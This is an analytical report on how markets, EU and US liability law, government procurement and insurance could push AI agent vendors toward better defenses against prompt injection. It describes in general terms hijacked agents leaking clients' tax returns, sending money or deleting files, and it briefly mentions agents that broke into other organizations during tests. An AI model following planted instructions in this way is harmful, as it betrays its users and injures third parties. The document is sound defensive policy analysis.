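AI companies compete on security to some extent. Anthropic named a competitor's product and published its failure rate, which would make little sense if no customers cared. Google calls Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet", according to VentureBeat, but doesn't give absolute success rates. On PromptArmor's leaderboard, OpenAI's failure rate fell from 33.3 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4 percent with Grok 4.5 to 33.3 percent with Grok 4.7. But the Chinese company Moonshot's rate rose from 31.4 percent with Kimi K3 to 50.0 percent with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies would also have had reasons to improve without a leaderboard.

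This competition mostly rewards training rather than isolation, because the published scores mostly measure whether an attack fools the model. For example, a buyer who compared GPT-5.5 with and without CaMeL in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues would have seen only that the model completed fewer tasks with CaMeL. Better information about attack success rates could therefore push vendors further toward training and away from isolation, which limits the damage when training fails.

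Large customers can learn more than small ones. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask vendors for success rates in the setting they plan to use, treat a missing figure as "untested", and run their own attacks before deployment. A bank can do this, but a 40-person accounting firm probably can't. Small customers still benefit when demanding customers push a vendor to improve a product it sells to everyone, but they benefit less if the vendor offers stricter settings only to large organizations and leaves everyone else on the defaults.

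### What a comparable measure would need

A useful public measure would test complete products, starting with the default settings that most customers use, and state the version and settings tested. Attackers would adapt to each product and get the same time and number of attempts on each. Varied attacks would matter more than a large number of them because, as Zorz warns, thousands of test attacks may be one attack repeated. Testers would also need to change one thing at a time to tell whether a difference came from the model, the automated check or the browser tool. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, proposes a similar method, based on a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and tests each variable separately.

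The results should include the share of legitimate tasks each product completes, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also separate attacks by the harm they cause because, as CAISI points out, an average counts a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email the same as one that steals a user's files. To measure how much isolation helps, testers could assume that an attacker already controls the model's output and measure how much damage the product still allows. An agent with strict limits on its actions would do well on that test even if its model were easy to fool.

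The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues comes closest so far to a test that buyers could use. British and American government institutes took part, and the organizers keep most of the successful attacks private and plan quarterly updates with new scenarios. But it tested models in simulated settings rather than products as sold, and it turned off extended reasoning for most of them. Several of the companies whose models it tested also sponsored it, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Their involvement gives the companies attack data they can use to improve their models, which is good for security but means each new round needs new attacks.

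Someone has to pay for these tests repeatedly, because vendors update their agents every few weeks and an old score may no longer describe the product on sale. A single buyer would rarely find it worthwhile to fund a test whose results every other buyer could read for free. A vendor that expects to rank near the bottom has no reason to pay either.

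## Would liability law make vendors pay for better defenses?

Liability can give vendors a reason to build better defenses even when buyers can't recognize them in a product trial, because a vendor that has to pay for successful attacks saves money by preventing them. It can also protect people who never chose the agent, such as the accounting firm's clients. How well it works depends on which losses the law covers and whom it holds responsible.

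### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it would prevent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that hijackings of the inbox assistant cost the accounting firm and its clients an average of $1,000 a year. For $200 per customer, the vendor could isolate the assistant and prevent $800 of that loss. The firm could get similar protection by having staff screen every incoming email, but that would cost $5,000. The vendor spends the $200 if the law makes it pay for hijackings, but if the loss stays with the firm, screening costs too much to be worthwhile and the preventable $800 loss continues.

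The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if everyone affected can bargain easily, it doesn't matter whom the law holds liable. In that case, the firm could offer the vendor $300 for the isolation. Here, though, the firm can't easily check what it would be paying for, and its clients take no part in the negotiation.

It is harder to agree on who the cheapest avoider is, because four parties control different precautions:

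- The model provider can protect many products at once by training its model better, but it doesn't know which tools each vendor will connect.
- The agent vendor chooses the architecture and the default settings.
- The deployer knows which files are sensitive and can often keep the agent away from them.
- The user knows what the task requires, but may have stopped reading approval prompts long ago.

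Often more than one party should act. In the example, $200 of loss remains after the vendor isolates the assistant. The firm could halve that by spending $50 to keep old tax returns out of the assistant's reach. If the vendor paid for every loss, the firm would have no reason to spend the $50. Many legal systems deal with this by awarding careless victims less compensation. That makes sense for the firm but not for its clients, who could not have prevented the loss.

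The vendor is the best candidate to pay for losses that isolation or safer defaults would have prevented, since nobody else can change those parts of the product. The case for making the deployer pay is stronger when the deployer gave an agent access to files the task never needed.

### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will make companies that sell software in Europe bear more of the losses from defective products. It gives people a right to compensation for damage from a defective product without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless, a standard known as strict liability. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

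Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in its September 2024 text, defines software as a product. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, extend this to AI systems and to software that customers use through the cloud.

Under Article 8, an agent vendor is liable for a defective model that it built into its agent, and the model provider is also liable if its model made the agent defective. Under Article 12, a victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can divide the cost afterwards. The victim therefore doesn't have to wait for a court to decide which company could have prevented the harm at lower cost.

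The provider escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design. It could argue, for example, that every model is somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection and that the vendor should have isolated this one. Article 11 gives the vendor no matching defense against the victim, so the vendor may end up with most of the liability.

A company that gives software away as part of its business can still be liable for it. Open-source software is exempt only if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw may be exempt for this reason, but a company that built it into its own product would be liable for it.

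Agents already on sale stay under the old law at first, and it was long disputed whether that law covered software. An update can turn an old agent into a new product if it makes the agent riskier and changes what the agent does in a way the vendor didn't foresee in its original risk assessment. An update that lets a chat assistant send email might qualify. It is less clear which law applies when someone subscribes to an unchanged cloud agent in January 2027.

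Article 6 limits the directive much more. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

The rule is stricter for data than for other property. A laptop used both at home and at work still qualifies, but according to the recitals, a file used in both places does not.

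### A leaked inbox, a drained account and wiped files

If a hijacked assistant sends a client's tax return to a criminal, the client usually can't get compensation under the directive. The recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it, and they exclude privacy violations and purely financial losses that don't result from covered damage. The client could claim for a psychological illness caused by the leak, but only if the illness was serious enough for doctors to recognize.

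The client might do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The client would normally bring the claim against the accounting firm, because the firm decides how to use the data. But companies that process data on a customer's behalf also have a duty to keep it secure. The client could argue that the vendor broke this duty by leaving out a well-known defense.

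The directive probably doesn't apply if the agent sends $2,000 from a personal bank account to a thief. The victim has lost money, but none of their property has been damaged. Even if the bank balance counts as data, the attacker hasn't corrupted it, because the bank's record correctly shows that the money left. Payment law matters more here, and it raises the same dispute again over whether the customer authorized the transfer.

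The directive helps most if the agent deletes someone's private photos. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), a Dutch consumer guide, explains that the owner can claim the cost of recovering them. The directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. But if a free backup exists, the owner may have no legally recognized loss. If the photos can't be recovered, compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.

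| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Another way to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked tax returns | No, unless the leak causes a recognized psychological illness | Data protection law |
| Money taken from a personal account | Probably not | Payment law |
| Deleted private files | Yes, including recovery costs | A contract claim |
| Deleted business files | No | A contract claim, usually up to the vendor's cap |

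The directive therefore covers accidents better than attacks. Agents sometimes delete files by mistake, but a criminal who hijacks one usually wants money or information, and the directive mostly leaves out those losses.

This limits how much the directive can change a vendor's incentives. In the earlier worked example, the vendor bore 6 percent of the harm and would add an automated check only if it bore more than 39 percent. Suppose deleted private files make up 5 percent of the harm. Even if every victim claimed and won, the vendor's share would rise to only about 11 percent. A vendor bearing 6 percent would already check just the riskiest tasks, so the directive wouldn't change that decision either.

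### When is a hijacked agent defective?

A victim with a covered loss still has to show that the agent was defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The factors courts must consider include safety-related cybersecurity requirements, and according to the recitals, a security weakness can be a defect.

The test is what the public at large has a right to expect, so it wouldn't be enough if vendors answered that nobody expects an AI agent to be perfectly secure now that they have all admitted prompt injection remains unsolved. Under the recitals, warnings can't make a defective product safe, so an "elevated risk" label wouldn't be enough on its own. A vendor can keep a weakness from being classed as a security bug by promising very little, but it couldn't avoid liability just by doing that.

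Article 7 also protects vendors by providing that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Codex wouldn't be defective solely because attacks succeed against it more often than against Claude Code. A victim couldn't win just by pointing to CaMeL either, but could use it to argue that people have a right to expect more protection.

The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the vendor's liability. Article 13 covers damage caused by both a defect and a third party's act, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. Without this rule, vendors could try to reduce their liability for prompt injections by blaming the attacker.

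A victim's carelessness can reduce the damages a vendor owes them. Suppose a user approves a command without reading it, and the agent deletes photos from a drive that the user shares with a partner. The vendor might owe the user less, but it would still owe the partner the full amount.

Whether the user was careless is also debatable. Under the recitals, a product's foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. Anthropic itself reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, so a court could decide that an agent was defective because it relied on users to read them.

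### Proof, excuses and contracts

Article 10 requires the victim to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. An ordinary user whose photos have vanished would find that very difficult without the vendor's records. If the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs of what the agent read and did. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

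If a case is so technically complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, even with the vendor's evidence, the court presumes either one that the victim has shown to be likely. The recitals mention AI systems specifically, and victims don't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can still try to disprove what the court has presumed.

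Disclosure might also reveal why a vendor left out a defense. For example, a vendor would have to disclose a memo that weighed a safer default against lost subscriptions if a court found the memo relevant. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith warns companies that many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers, so even legal advice about the decision could become evidence.

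Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It doesn't excuse a defect that people could discover but not fix. This seems a poor defense for a vendor, because people have known about prompt injection since 2022. A vendor might do better by arguing that an attack used a new kind of weakness. But the vendor would have to show that nobody could have discovered the weakness at any time while the vendor controlled the product, and vendors keep control of any agent they can update.

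Vendors also remain liable for defects that appear later because of their software or because they failed to supply a necessary security update. This gives them a reason to keep testing and repairing agents after the sale.

Article 15 forbids contracts that limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so the caps in vendors' terms would have no effect on these claims. The article doesn't mention indemnities between companies, so a vendor could pay a victim and then try to recover the money from the deployer under a clause like Docker's, though national contract law might prevent this in some countries.

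Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, which helps people who discover an attack late. National laws on group claims may also help, because few people would sue alone over €200 in recovery costs.

### Which countries are ready?

A directive doesn't normally let one person sue another until a country writes it into national law. Reed Smith reviewed all 27 countries less than four months before the deadline of 9 December. The table combines that review with later news from Germany, Sweden and Austria. Some of the other countries may have made progress since the review.

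| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Bill approved in committee in November | Sweden |
| Draft law prepared by the time of the review | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| Draft published in October | Austria |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
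| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release, announced Germany's vote in October. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's consultation ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

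Sweden will probably be late as well. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, gives a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027 for the new product liability law and a vote planned for 25 November. Victims in countries that are late would have to rely on existing law in the meantime.

The national laws should be very similar, because countries generally can't make the rules stricter or looser. They have some choice about the state-of-knowledge defense, and Finland plans to leave it out, as it has before. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for victims to use the presumptions in complex cases, though a court might have to decide whether the directive allows that.

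### Duties that don't depend on a lawsuit

Regulators can punish poor security even if no victim sues, which matters when victims rarely discover attacks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts. It generally covers agents that come as browser extensions or installed programs, along with the remote services they need, but usually not services that run only on a website.

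Computable's *Hoe de Cyber Resilience Act de regels verandert voor consumentenelektronica* (2026) explains that manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026. These reports could give regulators better data on real attacks, but vendors can report only the attacks they know about. A vendor might also argue that prompt injection is a known limitation of all language models rather than a weakness in its product.

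The rest of the duties, which start in December 2027, include shipping products with secure default settings and without known exploitable weaknesses. Taken literally, the requirement to have no known exploitable weaknesses might ban every agent on the market, so regulators will have to decide how much resistance to prompt injection is enough. The requirement for secure defaults looks more useful, because a regulator could ask a vendor that has already built a sandbox why its agent runs commands outside it by default.

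Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike liability under the directive, these fines don't depend on whether an attack deleted photos or leaked tax returns. A violation can also help victims prove claims under the directive, because Article 10 presumes that a product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

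The Act applies directly in every EU country, but national authorities have to enforce it. On 14 October, a German parliamentary committee approved a bill to implement the Act, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

The EU's AI Act adds less for most agents, because its rules requiring high-risk systems to resist attacks on the AI itself mainly cover uses such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. An ordinary inbox assistant would usually fall outside them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has also postponed these rules, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

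The AI Act already imposes duties on companies that train general-purpose models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August. It can demand information about safety practices and may eventually fine companies. Enforcement could lead to better training, but the AI Office has much less influence over an independent vendor that builds an unsafe agent around a well-trained model, and fines don't compensate victims.

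### Europe's dispute over further rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made claims that depend on a company's fault easier to prove. It might have helped people whose data was leaked or whose money was stolen, because national fault-based laws can cover losses that the product liability directive leaves out. But it wouldn't have made vendors pay for those losses unless they were at fault.

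*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed over the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that would also cover testing and development. She pointed out that if a phone charger explodes, people blame the manufacturer and don't call the product innovative.

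The comparison works best for the harm that the new directive already covers. Software that destroyed property would now lead to the same kind of liability as a charger that burned down a kitchen. It is harder to decide whether a vendor should pay when a stranger reads someone's tax return but causes no physical damage.

The AI Act can't replace liability law, because it mostly sets requirements for companies and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, opposed more regulation and argued that the Act already provides a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said the Act is enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents.

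Opinion doesn't divide strictly by party. Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who see gaps in the current law. Much of this debate stems from recent cases in which AI agents broke into other organizations during tests. A law written mainly for those cases might do little about prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks an agent that a customer is using normally.

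### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive. Victims mostly depend on state law, and many would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company's failure to take reasonable care caused their loss.

In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care with a simple formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

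*B* < *PL*.

The precaution may reduce the harm without eliminating it, so *PL* should include only the harm it would prevent. In the earlier worked example, the automated check prevented $90,000 of harm a month and cost $60,000, including $25,000 in benefits that users lost, so skipping it would be negligent. If attacks were half as common, the check would prevent only $45,000 of harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

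The table compares three rules and assumes that courts know all these figures.

| Rule | Ten attacks a month without the check | Five attacks a month without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears 6 percent of the harm | Skips it; everyone together loses $30,000 | Skips it, correctly |
| Vendor pays if it was negligent | Adopts it, correctly | Skips it, correctly |
| Vendor pays for every attack | Adopts it, correctly | Adopts it; everyone together loses $15,000 |

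Negligence does best here because the court counts the users' lost benefits, which the vendor leaves out. A real court would find this much harder, since nobody has a good estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The vendor is likely to have the best data on attacks and lost usefulness, and it will choose which figures to emphasize.

### Would isolation count as a better design?

American victims may also sue over a defective design. In many states, they have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The court weighs the added safety against the alternative's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness, so evidence that a defense makes an agent finish fewer tasks is relevant. Courts in some states consider instead, or in addition, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

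Victims could propose CaMeL as the alternative. A jury might accept the small drop in task completion that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 on equipment tasks, but it probably wouldn't accept the much larger drop for agents that control a screen.

The vendor could also point out that GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted every attack in the test. The victim would have to show that isolation would have stopped the attack that happened. This would be easier if the attack made the agent take an extra step, because CaMeL can't take a step that isn't in its plan. It would be harder if the attack only changed the content of an email the user had asked for.

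A narrower alternative would be more persuasive. Google already keeps Chrome's agent away from sites unrelated to the task, so a rival would struggle to argue that such a limit is impractical. A victim could also propose isolating only payments, which would leave the rest of the product unchanged.

Courts still disagree about when software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed under product liability law. Other judges may treat an agent as a service, and the victim would then usually have to prove negligence.

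### Purely financial losses

In the United States, even a clearly careless vendor may owe nothing if the loss is purely financial. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses unless the victim also suffered an injury or property damage. They do this partly to leave business losses to contracts and partly to prevent one mistake from leading to endless claims. There are exceptions, and the rules vary considerably by state.

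An accounting firm that lost money, a kind of loss the EU directive leaves out, would usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor, including the cap on the vendor's liability. The firm's clients have no contract with the vendor, so they might sue the vendor for negligence over identity theft. Some courts have allowed claims like this after data leaks, while others have rejected them.

Clients whose tax returns leaked but who haven't yet lost anything may also be unable to claim damages in federal court. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that such claims require a concrete injury, and that a risk of future harm isn't enough by itself.

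The clients could more easily sue the accounting firm, which owed them a professional duty to protect their records. But if the firm's contract prevents it from recovering the damages from the vendor, the lawsuit mainly gives the firm a reason to be careful. The vendor would have almost no reason to improve its defenses unless firms responded by demanding safer agents.

Senators from both parties have gone further, calling for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses these systems, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

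A law like this could help victims of prompt injection if it counted it as misuse when an attacker hijacks an agent, and made the vendor pay. Making users liable too would be riskier. It might persuade the accounting firm to limit what its assistant can open, but it could also punish the firm for a flaw only the vendor can fix. Criminal liability would be harsh for an unsolved engineering problem unless it applied only to intentional or reckless conduct.

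### What if victims can't trace the attack?

Liability works only if victims can prove that a hijacked agent caused their loss, and many will never learn that an agent was involved. Disclosure rules help only victims who already suspect the agent.

If only one in ten victims recovers their money, the vendor pays for a tenth of the harm, even under a perfect liability rule. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have proposed setting damages at the harm divided by the probability that the company will have to pay. For an attack that does $10,000 of damage, a vendor with a one-in-ten chance of paying would owe $100,000.

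American courts sometimes award punitive damages, but usually for especially bad conduct rather than because victims are hard to find. The EU directive only compensates victims for their losses. Regulatory fines can partly fill this gap, and so could a duty to keep detailed logs, which would let an investigator trace an attack to the email that started it. The logs would have to be secure because they would contain much of the same private information.

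### Would small vendors leave?

A single lawsuit could bankrupt a small vendor, and the cost of preparing for one could keep a new vendor from starting up. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds software with Claude Code in Austria, thinks the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small companies that make their own software.

A vendor with few assets may also take too little care. If it has $200,000 and faces a possible $5 million claim, it can lose only the $200,000 and will ignore the rest of the risk. Shavell called such companies "judgment proof". More liability does little to make them careful and may give them an advantage over larger rivals with more to lose.

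Society may be better off overall if a small vendor leaves the market because it can't pay for the harm it causes. But its exit is a real loss if it leaves because of legal fees or because a court might wrongly blame it. Small vendors could reduce this risk by building on a platform that already has isolation.

The directive also lets companies that use software from a small maker agree not to demand repayment from that maker after a claim. The victim can still recover damages from the larger company. The draft laws in Germany and Slovakia left this rule out, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

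### Would agents become too cautious?

A vendor that fears lawsuits may add confirmation prompts or make its agent refuse useful work, and much of the burden would fall on users. In the table above, the vendor that paid for the losses from every attack adopted a check that cost more than it was worth.

Fear of liability could also lead vendors to choose defenses that would help them in court. An approval prompt records that a person agreed, while isolation leaves no such record and reduces the number of tasks the agent can finish. If courts accepted every click as consent, vendors would have a reason to show more approval prompts, even though people often approve dangerous commands.

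Vendors are most likely to be too cautious under a rule that makes them liable for every attack. Under negligence law and the American test for design defects, courts weigh how much usefulness a defense would remove. Under the EU directive, the victim has to prove a defect, and most financial losses aren't covered. Vendors are still more likely to spend too little on defenses than too much, particularly against data leaks and theft of money.

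### What standard could courts use?

Nobody knows how to make an agent completely resistant to prompt injection, so a court can't simply require that agents never follow an attacker's instructions. If courts treated every successful attack as proof of a defect, vendors would be liable even after taking every worthwhile precaution. But if courts excused every attack because the problem is unsolved, vendors could skip precautions that already work.

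Courts would do better to judge a vendor by what its agent could still do after being hijacked. For the inbox assistant, a court could ask why the assistant was able to open fifty clients' tax returns to answer one email, and why it could send them to an unknown address. The court could answer both questions without deciding whether a better-trained model would have recognized the attack.

Vendors might reply that they followed normal industry practice, since McKerchar found that no mainstream framework had adopted the best-known forms of isolation. American courts treat industry practice as evidence but not as a complete defense. In 1932, Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable after the barges in tow sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and it didn't matter that most other tugs lacked them too.

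However, a radio was cheap and didn't interfere with a tug's work, while isolation can stop an agent from doing its job. The case therefore helps victims most when the missing defense would have barely reduced the agent's usefulness, such as a limit on who can receive tax documents. Judges may also be too ready to find fault once they know how an attack worked. A vendor could protect itself by recording which defenses it tested before release and how much of the agent's work each one prevented. But a victim could use the same records as evidence if the vendor had rejected an effective defense that prevented little work.

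## Can procurement rules and insurance change what vendors build?

A large customer can refuse to buy an agent until the vendor changes it, without waiting for a court to decide whether the agent is defective. Suppose, using invented figures, that isolating an office assistant would take a $1 million redesign. The vendor would hardly consider the work to keep the 40-person accounting firm, which pays $14,400 a year, but would probably do it to keep a government department with 50,000 users, which pays $18 million a year at the same price per user.

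Once the vendor has built the isolation, it can offer the feature to the accounting firm at little extra cost. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode spread this way, from large organizations to personal accounts, though there is no public sign that a customer required it by contract. A vendor could also reserve such a feature for large customers or leave it off by default. Buyers also bargain mostly for their own protection, so nobody negotiates for the strangers who receive malicious email from a hijacked agent.

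### What the US government requires

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the US government, put a standard AI clause into effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers agents, chatbots and similar products when they handle government data, and it overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor.

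Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through the clause paragraph by paragraph. Several of its terms would help a buyer worried about prompt injection:

- The government can run its own automated tests on the product as its employees use it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools.
- The contractor must report a material change that weakens the product's guardrails within seven days of identifying it.
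- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor.
- The contractor must provide a summary of the agent's recorded actions and sources, but only to the extent that the product records them.

Testing the product as deployed avoids relying on a model's score, which may reveal little about the agent built on it. The overlap between models matters because safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model to another, according to the UK government's *AI Insights*. But a vendor that relies on another company's model may not control the timing. In that case, it only has to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide early access.

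The accounts by Wiley, Zava and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, mention no requirement about prompt injection. The government could still test for it, because the clause allows assessments of safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. If it never tests for prompt injection, a contractor can use subcontractors' attestations and records of its own due diligence to demonstrate compliance, which show that somebody asked about security but not how often an attack succeeds.

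Vendors also influenced the clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to purchases of AI capabilities in general, while the final version covers only products in which a language model is a material feature. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to a later draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). An Nvidia executive argued that obligations should follow the data, and GSA then limited subcontractors' duties to those that handle government data. It also capped what a contractor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order. There is no public record yet of a vendor changing an agent's defenses in response to the clause.

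Governments also use their buying power for purposes other than security. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the first draft of the clause followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", a dispute over how the government could use the company's models. If a vendor can lose federal business for reasons like this, it has less to gain from spending on better defenses.

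### Guidance, standards and a bank's letter

The generative AI supplement to NIST's voluntary risk management framework describes direct and indirect prompt injection and recommends testing, but sets no pass mark. In January 2026, NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, asked the public how to secure agents and listed indirect prompt injection as a threat. The request may lead to more specific standards, but it doesn't require vendors to do anything.

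*AI Insights* also names both kinds of attack. It tells government teams to check a model's responses before passing them on and to automate continuous testing, and it warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots. It sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. The UK's voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April. The specification also requires testing but sets no maximum attack success rate.

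The best-known demand from a private buyer is an April 2025 open letter by Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer. He urged software suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out features, turn protections on by default, and provide continuous evidence that controls work in place of annual compliance checks. One of his examples was an AI calendar tool connected to corporate email, which is similar to the accounting firm's assistant, but he didn't discuss prompt injection. The letter isn't binding, though a bank of that size can put the same demands into its contracts.

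| Terms or guidance | Names prompt injection? | Binding? | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Not in the published accounts | Yes, in contracts that contain it | Attestations, records of due diligence, the government's own tests |
| NIST framework and its supplement | Yes | No | Testing recommended, no pass mark |
| *AI Insights* | Yes | No | Continuous testing, no pass mark |
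| UK code and ETSI specification | Yes | Only if a contract adopts them | Testing, no maximum attack success rate |
| JPMorgan's letter | No | No | Continuous evidence, in no fixed form |

The only binding terms in the table apparently don't mention prompt injection, and the documents that do are voluntary. None of them sets a numerical standard that an agent could fail, and there is no public record of a vendor changing a product because of any of them.

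### A requirement that a weak filter would fail

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts checking whether a car has brakes with measuring its stopping distance. Most security questionnaires resemble the first check. A buyer might ask whether the agent has a defense against prompt injection, whether the vendor has tested it on known attacks, and whether it records the attacks it blocks.

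A vendor could answer yes to all of these by installing a filter that recognizes a published collection of attacks. As *AutoDojo* found, such a filter can stop every fixed attack but miss many adaptive ones, and some filters also block much of the legitimate work. The checklist would catch neither problem. A requirement that measures the stopping distance could read like this:

> Independent testers, who know how the product is defended, get 20 attempts at each of 150 attack scenarios and may change the attack after every failure. They test the version and settings that the buyer's staff will use. The agent may carry out the attacker's goal in at most 3 scenarios. With the same settings, it must correctly complete at least 160 of 200 legitimate tasks, including at least 45 of the 60 that require following instructions from outside content. The vendor repeats the test before any major model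 change.

The numbers are illustrative, and a buyer whose agent makes payments would want stricter ones. The limit applies to scenarios rather than attempts because one weakness can produce many successful attacks. An agent that fails in 3 of 150 scenarios has a measured failure rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could be about 5 percent even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

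The minimum for legitimate tasks rules out an agent that refuses everything, and the 60 tasks with outside instructions rule out a filter that discards every suspicious sentence. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so the vendor gets credit for limiting the damage as well as for training the model to resist attacks. An assistant that can't send files to unknown addresses would pass a data theft scenario even if the planted text fooled its model.

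A test like this takes up to 3,000 attack attempts and a lot of expert time. A government department could pay for it, and GSA's clause seems to give the department the right to run at least the automated part. Zava advises buyers to keep control of their own test cases, which also makes it harder for a vendor to train on them. The accounting firm could not afford such a test, but it would benefit if large buyers made vendors publish the results.

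### How a premium could reward a defense

An insurer could do the testing on behalf of many small firms and spread the cost over all of them. It would also lose money if it judged an agent too generously, which an ordinary auditor wouldn't. Trout and colleagues propose this rough formula for the price of a policy:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

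The first three terms give the expected loss: the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use, and the amount of use. The "system" factor depends on the agent's design and defenses, and the "sector" factor depends on the kind of work. "Accumulation" is an extra charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant handles 200,000 tasks a year, one task in 50 million ends in a leak, and a leak costs $500,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. With a sector factor of 1.5, an accumulation factor of 1.2 and a profit margin of 25 percent, the premium is $4,800. If isolation has a system factor of 0.4, the premium falls to $1,920, and the firm saves $2,880 a year by choosing an isolated assistant. All these figures are invented.

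Real discounts are usually smaller. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25 percent for excellent security and nuclear insurers up to about 40 percent. A 25 percent discount would save the firm $1,200. If isolation costs the vendor $200 per customer, as in the earlier liability example, the two can still agree on a price that benefits both, as long as unfinished tasks cost the firm less than $1,000 a year. The firm can also see the discount on an invoice, whereas it would not have seen the attacks that isolation prevents.

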